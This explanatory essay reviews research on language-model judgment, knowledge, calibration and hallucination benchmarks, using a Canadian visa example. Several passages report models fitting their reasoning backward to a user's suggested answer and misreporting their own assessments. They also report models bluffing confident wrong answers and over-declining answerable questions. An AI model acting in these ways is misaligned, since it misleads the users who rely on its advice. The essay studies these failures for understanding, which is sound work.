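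A chatbot could make the same mistake with the visa limit. Canadian immigration is a familiar subject, and that familiarity might be enough to stop the model from declining to answer, even if it hasn't stored this year's figure.

Such errors are also hard for probes to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted two models' wrong answers by how strongly they depended on the subject of the question. To measure this, they blocked information from the subject's name and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. The wrong answer "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" depends strongly on the subject, because the model has learned a real association between Obama and Chicago and applied it to the wrong question. A guess about the birthplace of someone the model has never read about hardly depends on the name.

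For Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods separated wrong guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on associations. Training models to decline showed a similar gap, with refusal rates of 82% for the guesses and 33% for the association errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For the most popular subjects, 14% of answers were association errors and 34% were guesses, so about three in ten wrong answers were the hard-to-detect kind. For the least popular subjects, about one in a hundred wrong answers were.

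The old visa limit of C$8,019 would probably be one of the associated errors, since many pages connect that figure with the right rule. A probe that detects recall could therefore fail to detect this error.

### A shared axis for approval and assent

An adviser needs to know facts about people and places, but it also has to reach a verdict. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked whether models use separate mechanisms to decide what is good and what is true. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, and repeated the main tests on seven other models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

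Researchers gave a language model value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked it either to choose between support and opposition or to rate its support from 0 to 9. Using 134 of the 175 statements, with support and opposition roughly balanced, they applied principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation in the activations, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's verdict. The directions from the two response formats were also similar at that layer, with a correlation of 0.76.

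The researchers then steered the model along this axis while it did other tasks. Steering towards "support" made it classify more news headlines as positive. When it chose between words in a meaningless context, the same steering made it more likely to choose "correct" over "incorrect" but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". An axis found using opinions about abortion and similar topics therefore also affected how the model judged tone and whether it chose favorable words.

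Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis also covers factual claims by having the model judge statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'". They found the main direction of variation for this task, and the statements' positions along it had a correlation of 0.995 with their positions along the original axis. They call the shared dimension the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence means how good or bad something seems and assent means agreement with a claim.

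The figure of 0.995 overstates how similar the two directions are. If the statements the model accepts form one cluster and those it rejects form another, any direction that separates the clusters well will put the statements in nearly the same positions. Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves and found a correlation of 0.64 for this model, with a range of 0.38 to 0.80 across the eight models. These correlations are far higher than expected by chance, but the results fit overlapping mechanisms better than a single one.

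The axis also follows what a model accepts, which can differ from what is true. On the alphabet task, Lu and colleagues measured how well it predicted the model's own answers and the correct ones:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
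| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

In the two weaker models, the axis followed the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. In the largest model, the axis predicted the truth better than it predicted the model's answers, so the model may have assessed the letters correctly and then misreported some of its assessments.

### Reasoning that follows a push

Lu and colleagues next asked whether the axis affects only the final answer or also the reasoning that leads to it. They had the models write out their reasoning before answering whether one word comes before another in the alphabet, using 30 pairs of words. The models did the same for 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. The researchers steered each model towards the true answer or away from it.

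Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model got 95% of the alphabet questions and 83% of the factual questions right. Steering changed its accuracy sharply. The logistic regression coefficients for going from no steering to full-strength steering were 6.77 on the alphabet questions and 6.01 on the factual ones. If the logistic curves start from the unsteered accuracies, half-strength steering away from the truth would reduce accuracy to roughly 39% on the alphabet questions and 20% on the factual ones.

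The written reasoning changed along with the answers. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues call this a coherent hallucination, in which false reasoning logically supports a false answer. For the factual questions, each unit of pressure against the truth made coherent hallucinations about 20 times more likely relative to sound reasoning. A second model graded the reasoning, and its grades agreed well with human experts' grades on a sample of 120 responses.

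In other cases, the model selected different facts. When asked about toads and frogs, it described their differences if steered towards "no" and their place in the same biological group if steered towards "yes". Advice could be slanted in this way without containing any false statements. A chatbot that leaned towards telling the engineer to stay at home could correctly list the exclusions in her insurance but leave out the increase in the visa limit.

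The researchers also had the model evaluate in its own words 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth". Steering changed both its conclusions and the arguments it gave for them. At full strength, 66.7% of its arguments were still sound when it was steered to oppose the statements, but 36.7% were when it was steered to support them. Stronger pressure against the truth produced more coherent hallucinations on the factual questions in all eight models, and larger models were no less susceptible.

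Lu and colleagues describe the result as the "subordination of reasoning" to a verdict. Their experiments show that a push along the axis can change the reasoning as well as the answer, which a probe could not have shown. But they don't show that an unsteered model reaches its verdict before its reasoning. The steering formula adds the push to the whole sequence of activations, so it can affect every step of the reasoning. The push may have led the model to write that "i" comes before "h", and the conclusion may then have followed from that comparison.

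There is some evidence of backward reasoning without steering. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that included multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned having got 4 as the answer. The model can't compute that cosine directly, and it gave the value as 0.8, which leads to 4. Traces of its activations showed that it worked backward from the user's answer. When it needed the square root of 0.64, which it could compute, it did so and ignored suggested answers. This is only one pair of examples, but it suggests that a model is more likely to fit its reasoning to a conclusion when it lacks the knowledge to reach one.

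### Separating an assessment from its expression

A model could also assess something correctly and then give the wrong answer. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing how models had to express an assessment. They use "judgment" to mean only the internal assessment. Models judged whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another, and whether a response was safe. For the same answer, the researchers might ask "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" In other versions, "No" meant correct and "Yes" meant incorrect.

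The researchers first built a probe for the ordinary question by subtracting the average activation for negative cases from the average for positive ones. They then compared activations for the same case under different instructions, so the differences mostly reflected how the model had to respond. These differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically about eight, which the researchers removed from the probe. Finding these directions did not require knowing the right answers. For each kind of judgment, the researchers excluded the negated version of the question from the search.

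The AUROC figures for the negated questions show how much this helped:

| What the model judges | Original probe | Probe without the expression directions | Probe built for the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is correct | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Whether a statement follows | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Whether a response is safe | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The original probe did no better than chance at detecting whether a statement follows, while the corrected probe scored the right member higher in about 83 of 100 pairs. The models' own answers to the negated question about correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.665. When a model's answers to the ordinary and negated questions contradicted each other, the corrected probe still matched the answer to the ordinary question, with an AUROC of 0.953.

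The assessment appears in the middle of the network, before the disruption. Halfway through the layers, the original probe scored between 0.78 and 0.79 on the ordinary question, the negated question and the question with its responses reversed. Nine-tenths of the way through, it scored 0.81 on the ordinary question but only 0.63 on the negated one.

These results matter for advice because people can phrase the same question in opposite ways. The engineer could ask whether Canada would admit her or whether it would turn her away, and a model might assess her case the same way both times but give contradictory answers. But the corrected probe misranks about one pair in five when used to judge correctness, so an assessment it isolates can still be wrong.

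The results also make the Valence-Assent Axis harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues varied the response symbols, but a higher rating always meant more support and "A" always meant support. The axis may therefore combine a favorable assessment with a tendency to answer affirmatively, and steering along it could affect both. Jang and colleagues steered models along their original probe's direction, and the answers shifted as expected. They did not steer the assessment and its expression separately, and they say they have shown that the two are separate in the activations but not yet in the model's mechanism. Their experiments also covered only yes-or-no judgments.

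### One fact stored for several tasks

A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it in a judgment. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether a model stores each fact once and draws on it for every kind of question. The study followed 230 facts, such as capitals and official languages, through the training of two Olmo models. Each fact appeared in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on the same stored fact, a model that could retrieve it in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had already learned to handle. The smaller model failed to do so in 47.9% of cases and the larger one in 50.3%.

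Some of these failures may only mean that recognizing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. Elhelo and colleagues therefore also intervened on trained models, searching for small sets of components that a model needed for one fact in one format. In one experiment on official languages, removing such a set reduced accuracy for that fact and format by 29–89%, while accuracy for other formats and other facts fell by at most 8%. The search was designed to favor components with such specific effects, so the results show that separate stores exist, but models may also have shared ones.

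When models reason, they seem to draw on several stores of knowledge at once. In a test on the locations of landmarks, removing the components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Removing the components for another format hardly affected direct answers but did more harm to answers that followed reasoning. This helps explain why reasoning improved recall in the behavioral tests.

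None of the six formats was a request for advice. If advice works like another format, a chatbot could correctly state the visa limit when asked and still recommend against the job as if the limit were lower. Asking it to reason first might help it recall the limit, unless it was already reasoning to justify a verdict.

### Whether facts or verdicts come first

These studies support two accounts of how models judge. On one account, a model bases its judgment on stored knowledge but often expresses that knowledge badly. The probes that found unspoken answers and the work of Jang and colleagues support this account, as does an intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a prompt about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Its activations represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never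 mentioned. When researchers suppressed that representation, the model instead suggested asking about appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. Its original suggestion therefore depended on a diagnosis it had inferred from medical knowledge.

On the other account, a model leans towards a verdict first and then finds facts to support it. The steering experiments show that this can happen, and the cosine example shows that it sometimes does. For questions where the model has the relevant facts, I find the evidence for judgment based on stored knowledge somewhat stronger, because in one case changing the knowledge changed the recommendation. The verdict-first account is more plausible where the facts are missing, so both accounts could be true of the same model on different questions.

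The time at which a verdict becomes readable can't settle the matter, since an early verdict may itself result from quickly using a stored fact. A better experiment would take decisions that depend on one fact the model has stored, and intervene separately on the fact and on the verdict before the model starts to reason:

| Intervention | Prediction if the verdict depends on the fact | Prediction if the verdict comes first |
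|---|---|---|
| Replace the stored fact with a different one and leave the verdict axis alone | The recommendation changes | The reasons change but the recommendation stays |
| Push the verdict axis, then stop before the reasoning begins | The reasoning recalls the fact and restores the original recommendation | The reasoning finds support for the new verdict |

In the engineer's case, researchers would replace the model's representation of C$27,162 with that of C$8,019 and see whether it stopped recommending the job. They would need to ask for the recommendation in both positive and negative forms, so that they did not mistake a failure to express the recommendation for a change in it. They would also have to replace the fact in the components that the model uses when it gives advice. If they replaced it only in the components used to answer a direct question about the limit, the recommendation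 might stay the same even though it depended on the fact.

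## Whether models know what they do not know

Even a chatbot that has not learned this year's visa limit could serve the engineer well if it told her so and sent her to the immigration department's page. To do that, it needs some sign that the figure it is about to give is unreliable. In an encouraging early result from 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

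In that research, "confidence" meant the probability the model assigned to an answer. A chatbot's user never sees that probability, only whether the model answered, words such as "probably", and sometimes a percentage the model has written. That percentage is generated text, so a model can write "I'm 90% sure" after an answer to which it assigned a much lower probability.

### Calibration before and after post-training

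Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because of how it penalizes errors. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 90%, but that answer is right only 70% of the time. The model's average penalty is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or 0.76. Lowering the 90% to 70% would reduce the average penalty to 0.61, the lowest possible.

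Kalai and colleagues use a more general version of this argument. Take all the statements to which a model gives more than some cut-off probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. Differentiating the average penalty at s = 1 gives:

slope = (model's total probability for these statements) − (their share of real text)

If the slope isn't zero, a very simple adjustment would improve the model's predictions. A well-trained model should therefore have little miscalibration of this kind.

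Post-training can remove this pressure. Suppose training gives the model one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, and a question has two possible answers, with a 70% and a 30% chance of being right. A model that always gives the likelier answer averages 0.7 points, while one that gives each answer as often as it is right averages 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Such training pushes the model's probability of giving the likelier answer towards 100%, whether that answer is right 70% or 99% of the time. GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits this explanation. But the information about reliability need not disappear. The probes that separated right answers from wrong ones worked on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

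### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining overconfidence to the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and subtracts c points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect:

score for answering = p − c(1 − p)

Answering is better than silence when this is above zero, which means when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Most tests set c to zero, so a model should answer whenever it has any chance at all. A random birthday is right once in 365 times, which still beats "I don't know". For a model to gain by answering only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the penalty has to satisfy c/(1 + c) = t, so:

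c = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only if confidence exceeds | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The right confidence threshold depends on how much harm an error would do to the person who asked. If acting on a wrong visa limit would hurt the engineer nine times as much as getting the right one immediately would help her, she should want the chatbot to give a figure only when it is more than 90% sure. She could accept a much lower threshold for a restaurant recommendation.

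A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is informative. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0, so that a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time would keep answering and lose 0.2 points per question on average (0.7 − 3 × 0.3). A calibrated model that gives 70% to every answer would avoid that loss, but only by declining every question. To decline selectively, a model also needs discrimination, meaning that it tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

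A model that is unsure can give a less specific answer instead of guessing or declining. Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs are often needlessly specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be safer. A chatbot unsure of the Canadian limit could say that it is about three times the average cost of care and changes every January, which would be enough for the engineer to find the right page.

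Kalai and colleagues illustrate the scoring problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows below follow from the first three:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Share of given answers that were right | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
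| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, but it was wrong nearly three times as often. With a penalty of more than 0.04 points per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. With a penalty of one point, both models would have done better to decline every question, so even gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed too much by that standard.

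Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, since a few separate hallucination tests can't offset hundreds that reward guessing. There is some evidence that developers don't need to wait for this change. In Kalai and colleagues' own example, OpenAI released a model that scored two points lower on accuracy than its predecessor but made far fewer errors.

### How often leading models guess

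One widely followed benchmark already penalizes errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a company that tests AI models, measures factual recall in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of one point. The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate":

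hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. Artificial Analysis published figures for Google's and Anthropic's models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and added OpenAI's newest models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

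| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

It would be a mistake to read the first row as saying that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, and we ignore partly right answers, the share of given answers that are wrong is:

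(1 − a)h / [a + (1 − a)h]

If a model is 60% accurate and has a rate of 59%, it answers 23.6% of all questions wrongly, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. With a rate of 4%, only 2.6% of the answers it gives would be wrong. Astra's accuracy is probably above 60%, since only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. At 68% accuracy, about 22% of Astra's answers would be wrong.

The rate can also mislead on its own. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would have a rate of 100%. A model that got ten right and ten wrong and declined the other eighty would have a rate of 11%, even though half of its answers were false.

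For three of these models, the published accuracies and net scores allow a fuller comparison. (Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy here follows from its net score of 48 and its rate of 50%.) The last two rows are my estimates of how they would score under heavier penalties, from rounded figures:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48% | 58% | 65% |
| Wrong | 2% | 5% | 17% |
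| Share of given answers that were wrong | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| Penalty of 3 | 42 | 44 | 13 |
| Penalty of 9 | 29 | 16 | −91 |

Each of the three models is best under some penalty for wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 is best for someone who can check every answer without effort, Carbon for someone who wants at least 50% or 75% confidence, and Argon for someone who wants 90%. The comparison only shows how the models behave under one set of instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 might decline to answer more often if it were told the penalty was heavier.

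Models that rank close together overall can differ this much because that ranking hardly depends on whether they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in the company's Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination 5%. The rest comes from tests of other abilities, such as coding and scientific reasoning. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4% without losing accuracy, it would gain less than three points on the index, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model will admit when it doesn't know something.

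Knowing more also does not make a model more likely to admit when it does not know. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark's published list, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gave wrong answers to about 22% of questions, or roughly 69% of those it did not answer correctly. One reason, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how far to trust itself.

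### Whether models decline the right questions

A low rate could mean only that a model declines a lot. If it declined at random, it would lose right answers as fast as wrong ones. Google's recent models provide a rough test, because their rates fell quickly on the same version of the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, as *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts its successor's 38 points lower. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) then gives 15% for Argon. Together with their accuracies, these rates imply approximately the following:

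| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% |

The share of questions Argon answered was 19 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, with 5 points fewer right answers and 14 points fewer wrong ones. About 71% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right, so removing 19 points of its answers at random would have lowered its accuracy by 13 or 14 points. This suggests that Argon declines mostly where its answer would have been wrong, though the calculation is only approximate because the models also differ in what they know.

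(Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% in October without any change in the model, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Rates from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable.)

Models across the field have also improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones, so their net scores were just above zero. Carbon now scores 54 on a harder set of questions.

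These results count against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model's "I'm not sure" reflects no internal signal of confidence. In the earlier steering experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names, changing a crude internal signal of recognition changed whether a model declined to answer. The benchmark comparison can't refute the claim, because models might just have learned which topics are difficult.

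### Questions that nobody can answer

A chatbot that doesn't know the visa limit can search for it. The engineer may also ask whether the Canadian dollar will be worth more in a month, so that she can decide when to move her savings, and no search can answer that. Statisticians call uncertainty of this kind aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the event itself rather than from the adviser's lack of information. The best reply is that nobody can reliably predict the exchange rate.

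Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested whether models give that reply. The main experiment used 40 cases about whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later. The dates fell after the models' training data ended, and the outcomes were evenly balanced. Each of 12 leading models played an analyst helping a client. It could give a probability, call a search tool that returned nothing from the future, or decline because no tool or analysis could reliably settle the question. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment and varied what the models saw:

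| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices, ten periods apart | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel contained figures that traders use, such as moving averages and momentum measures. The last row shows that models noticed when a panel belonged to the wrong asset. To test whether the information mattered or only its appearance, Aggarwal needed false panels that a model could not detect. A further experiment with 24 events used values for the same asset from another date and kept the panel consistent. Models committed in 24.5% of cases with a small panel of real figures, 37.6% with a full panel of real figures, 38.3% with six false indicators, and 36.8% with every number false.

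The models' failure was that they predicted more often when given a full set of numbers, although even the true numbers could not settle the question. Missing the fabrication was not a failure, since Aggarwal designed it to be undetectable. In a test of seven of the models on cryptocurrencies, the share of cases in which they made a prediction rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

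Individual models differ widely from the averages. In the fabrication experiment, most of the effect came from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4.2% of cases with the small panel, 62.5% with the full one and 70.8% with six false indicators. Four models never committed (though one mostly produced unreadable output), and three nearly always did. These rates also depend on the questions. With the full panel, Claude Haiku 4.5 committed in 45.8% of cases in this experiment but in none of a later set of questions on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12.5% to 86.1%. We therefore can't tell from one such experiment which model is more cautious.

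Inability to read the panels doesn't explain the results. In the later set, Aggarwal asked answerable questions about the same panels, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models never declined one, and 858 of their 859 answers were correct.

A more serious objection is that many of these commitments were mild. The models could answer with a probability near 50%, which is reasonable for a coin flip. If we count only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, commitment with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. On average, the stated probabilities were 4.7 points from 50% without a panel and 7.7 points with one. The experiment therefore shows a large change in willingness to make a forecast, but only a small one in stated confidence. Aggarwal considers the weather questions the weakest part of the evidence, because their panels included a rain forecast that may have had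 some predictive value.

The stated probabilities were also poor. With the full panel, their Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from answering "50%" every time. Miscalibration added 0.039 to the starting value of 0.250, and discrimination subtracted only 0.008. When models put the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%, the price rose 35% of the time, and when they put it between 35% and 45%, it rose 67% of the time. Comparing only averages would have missed this, since the models' average forecast was 49.1% and prices rose in 50.6% of cases.

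This doesn't mean one could profit by betting against the models. The 257 forecasts came from only 40 cases, and the models agreed with each other 90% of the time, mostly predicting that recent price movements would continue. A few market reversals could have made them all wrong together.

### Knowing and acting

Aggarwal then had the models classify each question before choosing what to do. In 90% of cases with the full panel, they labeled the question irreducible, meaning that no available evidence could settle it. Commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the improvement. Across the no-panel and full-panel conditions, models committed in 4 of the 910 cases they had labeled irreducible. Nearly all the commitments that still occurred were in cases they had labeled differently.

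Aggarwal concludes that models already have the judgment but don't use it when they act. This would resemble the earlier finding that a model can assess an answer correctly and still respond wrongly. But writing the label may itself cause the restraint. Once a model has written that nobody can predict a price, it will probably decline to predict one, whether or not it had already made that assessment. A better test would be to ask for the label in a separate conversation and see whether it predicts which questions the model declines when not asked for a label.

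Another result somewhat supports Aggarwal's reading. Six openly available models estimated how much of a predictive edge they had. With the best cut-off, these estimates sorted answerable from unanswerable questions correctly 83.7% of the time, while the models' own decisions to answer or decline were correct 67.9% of the time, or 73.9% excluding searches, which the lower figure counts as errors. The models' text therefore contained information that their decisions did not fully reflect.

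On either reading, someone who wants a forecast from a chatbot can take the precaution of first asking it whether anyone could know the answer. This is most useful when the chatbot has just received many impressive but irrelevant figures.

### Training models to abstain

Developers could also build the restraint into the model. The most direct way is to use the scoring rule as a training signal, with one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty for an error. But a model that is usually wrong at first may learn to decline everything, which leaves no right answers for training to reinforce.

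Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a different reward in 2025, which has the model state a confidence q with every answer. It gets one point if the answer is right, minus the Brier penalty for q:

reward = o − (q − o)²

Here o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward peaks at p², when its stated confidence q equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if its stated confidence is 70%, but 0.45 if it is 90%. A model can still increase its reward by being right more often, so this reward doesn't encourage ignorance.

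Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a tiny model by current standards, with examples instead of rewards. The 540 training cases were invented, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases came with a detailed but useless panel. Aggarwal paired these with cases in which a panel did settle the question, so that the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw one. After training, the model committed to an answer in none of the original 40 market cases, and it also declined most unanswerable questions about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather.

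Tests of abstention can reward a model for declining every question, which mirrors the flaw Kalai and colleagues found in tests of accuracy. Aggarwal had set a target score of +42 in advance, but three-quarters of the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have scored +50. Every unanswerable question also used the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a model could have separated them perfectly by looking for that word. Aggarwal therefore built another set in which the answerable questions were also about the future. The trained model wrongly declined only 2 of 72 questions there, which suggests that it had learned to do more than look for that word.

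The training's drawbacks appeared when the format of the reply changed. The trained model reliably declined unanswerable questions when it could reason before answering, but did so much less reliably when a rigid format prevented this. In that format it also got questions wrong that it otherwise answered correctly, and the model from one training run declined 45.8% of the answerable weather questions. A model trained on a slightly smaller set gave an answer and a probability for all 48 unanswerable questions. Many companies put language models behind forms that accept only a fixed set of replies, so a chatbot that declines questions it can't answer in open conversation may stop doing so inside an insurer's or employer's software.

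## Experiments that separate judgment from knowledge

A chatbot needs to say that it lacks a fact only if it can't judge well without that fact. Several experiments bear on whether models can judge well without relevant facts, mostly by comparing what a model knows with how it judges.

### What would count as a dissociation

A dissociation is a finding that one ability is present without another that was thought necessary for it. Neuropsychologists have long used such findings. For example, some people with amnesia get better at a new skill with practice even though they can't remember practicing, so learning a skill does not require remembering the practice.

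A model that judged well without the relevant facts would show that its judgment does not need them. Bad judgment despite having the facts would show only that facts are not enough. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates this kind of failure with a patient who has epilepsy, collapses and turns out to have complete heart block, a fault in the heart's electrical signals. A model that fixes on the epilepsy and answers "seizure" has the facts it needs and still judges badly. This is a serious defect in an adviser, but it does not show that good judgment is possible without facts.

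Good judgment without facts is hard to demonstrate. The missing fact has to matter to the decision, and the model's verdicts have to be better than a rule of thumb such as "go ahead and apply". The model must also really lack the fact. Failing a quiz question doesn't prove this, because the model may have learned the fact but failed to recall it.

Researchers have to compare a model's knowledge and judgment case by case, because averages don't show whether it misjudges the cases in which it lacks the decisive fact. Suppose a model knows the decisive fact in 70% of cases and judges 70% of cases correctly. It might misjudge every case in which it lacks the fact, or it might judge all of those cases correctly and make its mistakes in cases where it knows the fact.

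Experiments can also keep the required knowledge the same and change the form of the question. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the answer options in medical questions, because near-perfect scores on medical benchmarks could come from reasoning or from statistical patterns in the training text. A model that reasons about why an answer is right should do better on the altered questions than one that has only learned which answer usually goes with such a question.

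### Rating news outlets

The best-known experiment on this subject is in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), from the research group that coined "epistemia" for when plausible language replaces evaluation. The researchers gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts assess news sites' editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

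The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable outlets but often rejected reliable ones too. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of the reliable outlets and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study with three models and 2,302 outlets, reports 33% for GPT-4o mini. In both versions, the models wrongly rejected right-leaning outlets more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

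Each model also listed keywords to explain its ratings. In the published version, keywords for unreliable outlets included "conspiracy", "misinformation" and the names of politicians, while those for reliable outlets included "local news" and terms for neutral reporting. Keywords that only summarized a site's content were similar for both groups. Loru and colleagues infer that the models may rely on word associations and statistical patterns instead of applying standards in context. Sapienza University's press announcement of the study, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, makes the same claim without the "may".

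The ratings correlate with certain words, but the data don't show that the words cause the ratings. The models wrote the keywords on request, and a model can give reasons that played no part in its verdict. A homepage full of stories about the "deep state" would also make a human expert suspicious.

Another of the study's tests points to a different explanation. Loru and colleagues gave the models only each outlet's web address and measured their success by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

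F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Giving every outlet the same rating would score 0.65 or 0.68, depending on which rating counts as positive, so the models' scores are less impressive than they look. But the address-only scores are still high enough to suggest that the models already had associations with many of the outlets or picked up clues from their names.

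The experiment is therefore a poor example of judgment without knowledge. The model may have learned relevant facts about a site, such as that it published false stories about vaccines, or it may have learned only the site's bad reputation and be repeating other people's judgments, perhaps including NewsGuard's. Researchers could test how much the ratings depend on memory by showing the model a reliable outlet's homepage under an unreliable outlet's address, and vice versa. If the ratings matched the address rather than the page's content, they would come mainly from memory.

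Loru and colleagues also compared agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 Italian speakers who were not experts. Both groups chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at each outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a rating. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups rated, the agents recognized every unreliable outlet but also classified many reliable ones as unreliable. The people's ratings had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

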